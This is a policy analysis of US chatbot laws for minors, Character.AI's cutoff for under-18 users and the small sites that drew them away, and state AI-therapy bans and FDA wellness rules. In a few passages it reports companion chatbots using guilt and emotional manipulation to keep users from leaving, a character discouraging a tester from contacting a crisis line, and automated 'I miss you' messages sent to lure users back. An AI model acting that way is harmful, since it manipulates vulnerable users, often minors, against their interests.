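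New York's law prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for minors. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm or secrecy. Others are ordinary chatbot behavior, such as flattering the user, offering personal opinions, or using personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

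These restrictions also affect adults, because a company may offer the features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has checked the user's age by an approved method. Self-declaration counts only when users say they are minors. The company must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

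An earlier version of the bill defined a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet it required companies to check every user's age before offering the features. The Business Council of New York State called these standards contradictory in its opposing memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The signed text still has both provisions. They are compatible, since a company must meet both conditions, but the group was right that together they reach every user. A company can avoid checking ages only by removing the features for everyone who hasn't been checked.

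Unlike SB 243, this gives adults a reason to switch to less regulated chatbots. A New Yorker who wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about a divorce will have to pass an age check, find a seller that ignores the law, or run an open-weight model at home. A VPN might also work, though the seller's legal duty depends on where the user physically is.

### Broad definitions in other states

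Five of the twelve laws (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction," whether or not it can meet social needs, according to Tobey and colleagues. Most of the others require human-like features and a relationship that lasts over several conversations. In the five broad laws, the definition alone would cover the help window in a banking app, so the exclusions matter more. Hawaii is the only one of the twelve states without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

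Connecticut also has an unusually strict rule for minors. A company may not offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. In 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for minors. Connecticut's law might have the same effect.

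### The carve-out for chatbots inside other services

In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law but were easier on companies. All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, as Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March. The exemption could have covered popular chatbots from Meta and Google, depending on where people used them.

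Transformer found that Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that a Google representative had suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not respond to questions about the carve-outs. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had seen no model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see." The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused lobbyists of supplying whole bills. The similar wording suggests some coordination, but none of this establishes who wrote the carve-out.

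The carve-out did less well in the final laws than its critics feared. Four of the six bills became law:

- Georgia's bill never had it. Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy, wrote that this put Meta and Google "squarely in scope."
- Hawaii's law apparently dropped it, since Tobey and colleagues found no exceptions of this kind there.
- Colorado narrowed it.
- Idaho probably kept it. The bill included it in March and became law that spring, and Whiteboard Advisors observed soon afterward that most comparable laws exempt embedded chatbots.

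Nebraska's bill stalled, and the state passed its chatbot rules in a different one. Arizona was not among the twelve states in September.

Colorado's bill shows how the wording of an exclusion can affect which chatbots a law covers. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* excluded any chatbot that was a feature within a program that was not itself a conversational AI service. That would have exempted a chatbot inside a social network, even one that teenagers used as a friend. The House apparently removed this exclusion, because a Senate committee later added a narrower one as a new item. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* does not extend the exclusion to features of a social media platform or to designs that "simulate emotional companionship." The committee adopted the amendment on May 5, according to the Colorado General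 Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The Senate passed four more amendments on the floor, which may have changed the wording again, and the governor signed the act on May 29.

### Four products under three laws

The table compares how the laws treat a dedicated companion app, a general-purpose chatbot, a chatbot embedded in another service, and a talking toy that generates its own replies. The embedded chatbot has two rows because Colorado treats social networks and search services differently. For Colorado, the table uses the committee's wording on embedded features and the introduced bill's wording on voice devices. Some answers are predictions about how a court would read the wording.

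| Product | California (SB 243) | New York (S9051B) | Colorado (HB 26-1263) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered: "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Covered: "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Covered: "primarily simulates human conversation" |
| General-purpose chatbot | Probably covered: "capable of" does not depend on purpose | Almost certainly covered: it can respond "on topics outside of the specified purpose" | Probably covered, though a seller could dispute "primarily" |
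| Chatbot in a social network | Probably covered: no exception for embedded chatbots | Almost certainly covered, for the same reason as a general-purpose chatbot | Covered: the exclusion leaves out "a feature of a social media platform" |
| Chatbot in a search service | Unclear: it may do only "analysis related to source information" | Probably covered, though a seller could claim "research" | Probably excluded: "a feature within another software application" |
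| Talking toy | Probably covered if it can "sustain a relationship" | Covered: "via writing or sound" | Unclear: it may be a "voice-activated virtual assistant" |

All three laws cover the companion app and probably the general-purpose chatbot too, so a company gains little by calling its companion app a general assistant. In this respect, their definitions are better than one based on the seller's stated purpose.

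The search chatbot is the hardest to classify. It could qualify for California's exception for analyzing source information if it just summarizes web pages, but not if it also chats about a user's loneliness and remembers the conversation, because it would no longer do "only" that work. In New York, a company might argue that its search chatbot is solely a research assistant and that every topic is a research topic. A court would probably reject that argument because it would nearly erase the condition that an exempt chatbot must not respond on other topics. The company has a much better case in Colorado, at least for a chatbot that answers questions on a search page. That case would not cover a separate chatbot app such as Gemini, even though the same company owns both.

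Talking toys matter here because almost all their users are children. California's exception for voice devices doesn't cover a device that sustains a relationship or is likely to provoke an emotional response, and many talking toys aim to do both. Colorado's bill, as introduced, had no such condition. These differences may not matter for toys, however, because California has also enacted a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports a five-year moratorium in New York.

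### The case for exemptions and the case against them

Companies have a reasonable argument for exempting some embedded chatbots. A writing aid in a word processor or a recipe helper in a grocery app poses little of the danger these laws address, and crisis protocols and annual reports cost money. American Innovators Network argued that California's SB 1119 would put disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Business Council of New York State warned that students from poorer families could lose AI tools they use in place of private tutors.

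This argument supports Colorado's narrower exclusion much better than it supports the original one. Whether a chatbot is built into another program is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. A teenager can become as attached to a character in a messaging app as to one in a separate companion app.

The two sides also disagree about privacy. Several of the six bills protected minors only if a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that they were minors. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that favors AI regulation, called the age provisions a "technical loophole," because a company could suspect that a user without an account was a child and still do nothing. Bagchi, by contrast, objected that a company can't verify that someone is a minor "without being privacy invasive." Colorado's final act requires companies to estimate the age of account holders and other users by commercially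 reasonable or generally accepted methods. This closes much of the loophole, but users lose some privacy.

Child-safety advocates have criticized some of the new laws. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. He later called S9051B the strongest law of its kind in the country. In Colorado, some advocates thought the final bill was too weak, according to Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups have written a model bill, described in EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, that would treat chatbots as products whose makers are liable for harm and protect users of all ages.

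OpenAI supported SB 1119, while a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. A large company with one prominent chatbot may find new duties easier to meet than a startup would, and may also welcome rules that bind its rivals.

### Uncovered use and users who move

Most criticism of the carve-outs is about gaps in coverage, which would leave minors unprotected even if no teenager switched apps. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem while "the protections are still not there for minors."

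Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a state confide in chatbots. Of these, 600 use a chatbot inside a messaging app, which the law exempts, and 400 use a separate companion app, which it covers. If 20 of the 400 switch to the messaging app because of the law, the displacement share is 5%. The coverage gap is the 600 who already used the exempt chatbot. Removing the exemption would protect all 620, but only the 20 who switched would be evidence of displacement.

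The number of people an exemption attracts depends on how the law changes the covered product. Under SB 243, the covered and exempt products would differ by little more than notices and reminders, so 20 might be too many. Under a law like S9051B, the covered app could no longer remember personal matters or claim to be a friend, which are much of why people use it. An exemption for embedded chatbots would be far more attractive under such a law, but New York did not include one.

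Sellers could also exploit an exemption for embedded chatbots by relabeling their products. A company could move a separate chatbot into a larger app and claim that it was now only a feature. Colorado's exemption excludes chatbots designed for companionship, so relabeling would be less useful for companion apps. There is no good evidence so far that any company has relabeled a product because of a chatbot law, or that SB 243 has led users to switch.

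### When a test will be possible

The best opportunity begins on January 1, 2027, when New York's S9051B and Colorado's act take effect. One news report gave June 1 for New York, but the bill text and most coverage give January 1. Laws in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington also take effect during 2027. California's and Hawaii's laws and New York's 2025 law are already in force.

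New York is the clearest test of whether age checks drive adults away. Neither New Jersey nor Pennsylvania was among the twelve states in September, so they could serve as comparisons if they pass no similar law. Researchers would need a panel like Comscore's to recognize New Yorkers who use VPNs. They should start collecting data before January, because companies may change their products early. If time on the large chatbots falls in New York relative to New Jersey and Pennsylvania while time on small companion sites rises, the age checks probably drove users to the small sites.

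Comparing Georgia with Idaho would be a better test of the exemption for embedded chatbots, assuming Idaho kept it. If teenagers in Idaho move from companion apps to chatbots inside social networks after the law takes effect, and teenagers in Georgia do not, the exemption is probably the reason. But the two laws differ in other ways, and Idaho's population is so small that a national panel might include too few of its teenagers.

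Both tests could fail if companies adopt one design for the whole country, as some adult sites seem to have done with age checks. Character.AI also restricted minors without a law requiring it, so some teenagers may have switched to substitutes before 2027.

Companion chatbot companies in California must start reporting to the state how many crisis referrals they make by July 1, 2027. These figures will help little in measuring displacement, because a fall in referrals could mean that fewer users were in distress, that a company had become worse at detecting distress, or that the users most at risk had gone elsewhere.

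## Character.AI's cutoff for minors and the smaller companion sites

Most of the state chatbot laws take effect in 2027, but Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot companies, had already cut off minors by November 25, 2025. Its users create, share and chat with characters. Before the cutoff it had more than 20 million monthly users, many of them teenagers. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 users of the company's official community on Discord, a chat app, and found that half of these highly engaged users were aged 13 to 17.

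### What Character.AI changed

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. The phase-out began in the United States on November 24 and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

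Character.AI replaced teenagers' chats with a feature called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure game. A user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has one generated, and chooses how the plot branches. This may satisfy teenagers who came for storytelling, but it is a poor replacement for a character they confided in.

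The company also changed how it determined users' ages. It used to ask for a date of birth, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned was easy to falsify. The new system combined the company's own model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. At first, the company estimated age from the type of character a user chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A teenager could pass that test, deliberately or not, by choosing characters that adults tended to choose. ParentsTogether, a child-safety group, welcomed the cutoff but complained that the company had not made clear how it would enforce it.

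Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," according to K-12 Dive. Futurism pointed out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits several families had filed against the company. One was brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the company's characters. After she sued, the company had tried a milder approach, with a more restrictive model for users under 18 and monitoring tools for parents.

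### What a company's decision can show about laws

No statute required the cutoff. California's governor had signed SB 243 about two weeks before the announcement, but that law still allows minors to use chatbots. Regulatory displacement has to be caused by a rule, so a teenager's move from Character.AI to a less restrictive site is at most a closely related case.

Character.AI's cutoff is still worth studying because some legislators want to make such cutoffs mandatory. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors. Character.AI's experience can show whether teenagers who lose a companion look for alternatives, and whether other sellers pursue them.

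Character.AI's cutoff is a poor guide to how many teenagers would move to other companion sites under a law. Its large rivals could keep accepting the teenagers it turned away, whereas a statutory ban would cover those rivals too. More teenagers might then quit companion sites, but those who kept looking would be more likely to end up on a small or foreign site that ignored the ban.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the bankruptcy does not show that it lost its users to rivals. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to court filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, and its attempt to save itself by making the product cheaper to run had failed. KQED's *Your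 Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) puts its monthly users at roughly 12 million, compared with an earlier figure of 20 million. The cutoff, a worse product and different counting methods could each explain part of that gap. The platform will continue under a new owner, which bid more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

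### The small sites that recruited its users

For its June 2026 investigation, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites and interviewed four people who had built one. After the cutoff, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," one of the four interviewees said.

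| Site | Users, by the developer's account | Recruitment | Age and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person site launched in March 2026 | Nearly 400 | Posts on Reddit and Discord | Developer could read every chat, though the site promised users privacy |
| One-person site, since sold | 100,000 | Reddit comments and a few paid influencers brought the first 10,000 | Developer read many chats and collected no data on age |
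| Site launched in January 2026 | Not given | Aimed at people leaving Character.AI | Core users "16 to 25, give or take" |
| Site run by a married couple | Not given | Posts on Reddit | Couple read flagged chats; minimum age raised from 13 to 16 |

The largest of these sites has 100,000 users, less than 1% of Character.AI's 12 million. State attorneys general have counted 2.1 million US accounts on Character.AI whose users declared that they were under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). Even if all 100,000 users of the smaller site were American minors who left Character.AI because of the cutoff, they would equal only about 5% of those accounts.

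The real figure for that site is probably lower, because its developer said only that his users were "on the younger side," and some of them may have joined before the cutoff. But many of the 2.1 million accounts may be inactive, which would make the 5% upper limit too low. There are also dozens of other small sites, though even a hundred of them with 400 users each would add only 40,000 people.

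Some former Character.AI users went to large platforms with few restrictions, which may matter more than the small sites. When Pornhub blocked visitors in US states, almost all the displaced time went to two large rivals. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that together received between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK. That is a large market, but a single total can't show whether the cutoff made any site grow.

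### Whether demand persists

The argument that banning companion chatbots for minors backfires has three premises: teenagers still want a companion after losing one, substitutes are easy to reach, and the substitutes are worse.

There is good evidence that many teenagers want something a ban doesn't provide. Blake and colleagues found that young people used Character.AI to manage their emotions, experiment creatively and work out who they were. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,628 Reddit posts from January 2023 to July 2026 about young people's use of AI companions. Emotional support and personal advice came up in 31% of the posts from teenagers' communities. The most common risk mentioned in those posts was attachment and dependence, at 19%. Berkane and colleagues also cite research on Character.AI's Reddit community in which heavy users described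 withdrawal and relapse.

Not every teenager who wants companionship wants another companion chatbot. Much of the use that Blake and colleagues describe was play, and a teenager who treated the characters as a game might be content with Stories or a different game.

Reddit posts are weaker evidence of where people went. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,078 posts that Character.AI users wrote before the cutoff. Some users complained that characters made roleplay too sexual or violent, while many complained that it wasn't sexual or violent enough. Users who wanted more sex or violence already had a reason to try less restrictive sites, so finding them there later would be weak evidence that the cutoff sent them.

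The posts that Berkane and colleagues collected continue for more than seven months after the cutoff. They studied how teenagers use companions and how parents respond, but they also published the posts' identifiers, so another researcher could count how many teenagers mentioned switching platforms before and after November 2025. The count would not show what share of users switched rather than quit, because people who quietly quit have little reason to post.

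### Whether substitutes are easy to reach

Teenagers can easily find and join substitutes for Character.AI. Small developers advertise where teenagers ask for alternatives, many sites check age with only a tickbox, and some offer free messages. General-purpose chatbots are even easier to switch to, since many teenagers already use one for homework.

A particular character is harder to replace, as some of the Chinese users found. A teenager who has spent months with one character may prefer to pass as an adult and stay on Character.AI, which circumvents the cutoff but doesn't involve moving to a worse site.

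### Whether substitutes are worse

The Bureau found companion-site characters built around self-harm, incest and coercion. The site with 100,000 users let people connect their own AI models, including open-weight models without safety training. Most of its chats were romantic or sexual roleplay, and its developer called what he read in them "quite disturbing." The smallest site automatically emailed messages such as "I miss you" to users who had been away for several days. Its developer could also see the photos users uploaded, and his software had labeled about a third of them intimate.

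But Character.AI had many of the same problems. In 2024, Futurism's journalists found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on the six most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving with guilt, fear of missing out or other emotional manipulation.

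Large companies can also expose private chats. During its bankruptcy, Character.AI sought a buyer for its users' accounts and chat logs, and 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The logs cover more than 21 million US accounts. The danger from such a sale differs from that of a lone developer reading chats at home, and it affects far more people.

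The small sites are probably still worse for minors. By the time of the cutoff, Character.AI had given minors a more restrictive model, and it was under pressure from courts, regulators and journalists. A site with one developer and no moderators faces little of that pressure. But the evidence comes from a few sites that journalists chose to examine, so it can't show how much worse a typical substitute is.

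The size of that difference matters because a ban can do more good than harm even if all three premises are true. Minors who pass as adults and chat as before leave total harm unchanged. The harm formula then reduces to a comparison between those who quit (*q*) and those who move (*m*), and the ban increases harm only if

*u* > *h*(1 + *q*/*m*)

If as many minors quit as move to a substitute, the cutoff does more harm than good only if the substitute is more than twice as harmful as Character.AI was. That threshold rises to four times as harmful if three minors quit for each one who moves, and falls to one and a third times if three move for each one who quits.

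### Critics of bans and child-safety advocates

Some prominent critics of bans make a different argument. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from a group that campaigns for an open internet, warns that minors would lose educational and creative tools and that liability rules would favor companies big enough to afford lawsuits. It does not predict that teenagers would move to worse sites. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. Ambrose also opposes bans for all minors because they cut children off from beneficial tools, and opposes age checks for every user because they make companies collect more personal information.

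Public Knowledge and Ambrose would both rather make chatbots safer for minors than exclude them. Public Knowledge prefers a restricted product for users under 18. Ambrose favors parental controls and a "child flag," a setting that parents can turn on when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. These proposals could reduce displacement, because a teenager who can keep using a tolerable chatbot has less reason to look for another. But a flag wouldn't help if a site ignored it or parents never turned it on.

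The main problem with a restricted product is that attachment itself may be harmful. Content filters can remove sexual messages, but they cannot detect emotional reliance, as Berkane and colleagues point out. Character.AI tried a restricted model before it ended open-ended chat for minors, and it gave much the same reason for ending it.

Child-safety advocates mostly thought the cutoff should have come sooner and gone further. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called it "a good start" but also "the bare minimum," and asked for laws "with teeth." Meetali Jain, whose organization represented Setzer's mother, told the Bureau that small competitors' pursuit of Character.AI's former users was "a race to the bottom." Advocates who want the small sites regulated too see displacement as a reason to extend the rules, not to let minors back onto the large platforms.

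Before the cutoff, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some minors might harm themselves after suddenly losing their companions, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI responded that it was phasing chat out slowly and giving teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. Halpern's warning is a stronger argument for a gradual cutoff than for no cutoff.

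### The missing numbers

The Bureau's reporting establishes that developers tried to recruit former Character.AI users and that some users came. It doesn't give the share of minors who did each of the following:

- quit companion chat, including those who kept only Stories;
- stayed by misstating their age or getting past the age estimate;
- moved to a general-purpose chatbot;
- moved to another companion site, whether large or small.

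Character.AI's new owner may be able to estimate the second number. It could look for accounts whose users declared an age under 18 before the cutoff and later gained adult access, and for new adult accounts on the same devices. Estimating the other three requires data from outside the company, such as a panel of teenagers' phones and computers.

Because 18-year-olds kept open-ended chat, researchers could compare their use of other companion sites with that of 17-year-olds before and after November 2025. If use rose much more among 17-year-olds, the cutoff would be the likely reason. Researchers would also have to ask teenagers, not only their parents, whether they used ChatGPT for companionship. In the Reddit posts, 27% of those from teenagers' communities and 5% of those from parents' communities mentioned emotional support as a benefit.

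Moves to general-purpose chatbots would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI is under much more scrutiny than a one-person site, so a teenager who switches to ChatGPT may not have moved to a less scrutinized product. But the death of Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT, shows that a well-known general-purpose chatbot is not necessarily safe as a companion.

### The gap in UK law

Small companion sites are a particular problem in the UK because the Online Safety Act was "not created to cover AI systems," as Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told the Bureau. Ofcom may be able to act if a chatbot encourages self-harm or shows pornography to a child, but the Act does not prohibit designing a chatbot to be manipulative, flattering or addictive.

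A small site can therefore raise two separate problems: noncompliance, which better enforcement would help with, and a coverage gap, which it would not. A site that offers pornographic material behind a tickbox is probably breaking the existing rules on age checks. But if it emails a lonely 15-year-old to say that a character misses them, it may be breaking no online safety rule.

In June 2026, Ofcom was investigating one larger companion service over its age checks, and the government was considering age limits for AI chatbots and curbs on addictive design. Tallulah Belassie-Page of the Online Safety Act Network wanted Parliament to strengthen the act so that "small but risky platforms" could not escape it. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wanted chatbots to meet safety rules before reaching the public, as toys and cars must.

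Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, doubted that banning small sites one at a time would achieve much. "You don't eliminate demand," she told the Bureau. Ofcom's record with small pornography sites is more encouraging, since most of those it investigated either introduced age checks or blocked UK visitors. But López also described users who teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards, and Ofcom would have no site to investigate if a teenager ran one at home.

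## Laws on AI therapy and products sold as wellness

At least nine US states have passed laws on AI therapy since 2025. Whether most of these laws apply to a product depends largely on what its seller claims it is. This gives companies a reason to drop the word "therapy" and keep the same chatbot. The laws also mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support although their makers don't sell them as therapy.

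### What Illinois, Nevada and Utah require

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, which could cover almost any supportive chatbot. But it exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy," so whether a product is exempt depends heavily on what its seller claims. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even under their supervision.

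Nevada's law took effect on July 1, 2025, with fines of up to $15,000. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars a company from stating or implying that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist or counselor. It also bars a company from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. This second ban applies to the product itself, so changing the label may not be enough to comply. The law has a self-help exception, but its wording protects advertising for self-help products and doesn't mention how a company programs them.

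Utah allows AI therapy and regulates it. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot that converses like a therapist if the supplier claims it can help with mental health conditions or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI and may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising for other products.

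The table applies the three laws to four kinds of product. Several answers are predictions because they depend on how a court would read the laws' wording.

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised as AI therapy | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, with disclosure and privacy duties |
| Same app relabeled as "self care" | Unclear: a chatbot may not count as "self-help materials" | Unclear: it may still be "specifically programmed" to give care | Covered if a reasonable person would still expect help with a condition |
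| General-purpose chatbot | Probably outside if its maker does not offer it as therapy | Probably outside: its maker did not program it specifically for care | Probably outside, though some users may expect such help |
| "Therapist" character made by a user | Probably prohibited, though the platform could blame the user | Probably prohibited, though the platform could deny that it "knowingly" made the claim | Probably covered, though on-screen warnings help the platform |

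### The states that followed in 2026

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more laws:

- Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently (in force since June 17).
- Tennessee prohibits AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals (July 1).
- Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice (July 29).
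- Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots and restricts how therapists use AI (August 12).
- Rhode Island requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy that a business provides or advertises (January 1, 2027).

Tobey and colleagues also include Delaware. Tennessee's law depends most on labels, since it targets claims to be a professional, not the conversations themselves. At the other extreme, Connecticut's companion chatbot law prohibits offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably offer mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Relabeling a product wouldn't help a seller avoid that rule, but the rule protects only minors.

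The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services by function, as services that work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions." A therapeutic decision is a final clinical judgment about diagnosis or treatment, so a company might argue that its chatbot comforts people but never makes such a decision. The law exempts studies approved by a research ethics or privacy board and lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized software.

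### The case for leaving therapy to professionals

Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois licensing department, said the goal was to ensure that only licensed therapists do therapy. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) quotes him as saying that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now." Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, told MindSite News (*AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*) that rules were needed so that "people needing therapy actually get therapy."

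Kyle Hillman lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers. He rejected the argument that chatbots could make up for a shortage of therapists and said offering a bot to people with serious illness or suicidal thoughts was "such a privileged position."

Therapists have a commercial interest in keeping out a cheap competitor, but licensing also protects patients. A licensed therapist owes them confidentiality and can lose the license for serious misconduct, a penalty that can't apply to a chatbot.

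The American Psychological Association, the main US psychologists' body, warns people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for treatment. But Vaile Wright, who oversees its work on health care innovation, thinks chatbots designed with experts and monitored by people could help users before they reach a crisis. Wright told Shastri that no such product was on the market, and called for federal regulation.

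Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory at Dartmouth College developed a therapy chatbot called Therabot, objected that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to show that an app is safe and effective. The objection is strong, because even a chatbot that passed every trial would be illegal there. Vermont's exemptions partly address this problem.

### Medical device or wellness product

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In its work on AI and mental health, the agency applied this test to products intended for a "psychiatric condition," according to its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). An app sold to treat depression counts as a medical device and normally needs FDA review.

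An app sold to help people relax can avoid that review. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on January 6, 2026, sets out a lenient policy for products that promote a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk. Sellers can claim that their products "promote relaxation or manage stress," but not that they treat a specific disease, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). The law firm Foley & Lardner reads the guidance as a sign that the FDA intends to relax its restrictions on low-risk products (*Digital Health Policy*, 2026).

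The same chatbot could fall on either side of this line, depending on whether its maker advertises help with "depression" or with "stress." The low-risk condition is the main limit on this relabeling. A stress app may well attract suicidal people, and if its replies could endanger them, the app is hard to call low-risk.

An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health on November 6, 2025, but did not focus on the broadly available AI tools that most people use. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, explained this scope at the start, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

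Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged the FDA to require at least two randomized trials before allowing a psychotherapy chatbot on the market. The agency had approved no such chatbot by early February 2026, according to Public Citizen (2026). Vermont's exemption for FDA-authorized products would therefore not have covered any generative AI therapist at that point.

Some lawyers think the FDA could already regulate more widely. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that health chatbots are legally medical devices. Its main example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI marketed it with a disclaimer that it is not a diagnostic tool. If regulators accepted the paper's argument, such disclaimers would protect companies much less.

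### Woebot, Ash and Earkick

Woebot was a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It launched in 2017, and in 2021 its maker received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA for a related product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation offers help with FDA review but is not an approval.

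Woebot closed its app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). A founder has reasons to blame a regulator rather than the business, but if Darcy is right, federal rules helped remove a cautious product while general-purpose chatbots stayed available without the same review. State therapy bans did not cause the closure, because Woebot announced it in April, before Illinois or Nevada had a ban in force.

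In July 2025, Slingshot AI launched its chatbot, Ash, as "the first AI designed for therapy" (*Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, 2025). By August 6, Ash was blocking new users in Illinois (Axios, *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, 2025). The company told them in a notice that the state was still working out its policies and "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (AEI, *Illinois bans AI therapy*). In a later version of the notice, it urged people to email their legislators, complaining that the law shut out Ash and similar apps but did nothing about the unregulated chatbots that legislators had meant to restrain.

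In November, Slingshot AI described Ash to the FDA committee as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. One slide showed a user asking whether Ash could act like a therapist, and Ash replying, "I'm not a therapist!" The company asked the FDA to apply its general wellness policy. Its emphasis had changed a lot in under four months, though Ash already carried a disclaimer in August that it did not replace professional help.

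Despite the new description, Slingshot told British users in January 2026 that it was withdrawing Ash because the product might break UK regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*).

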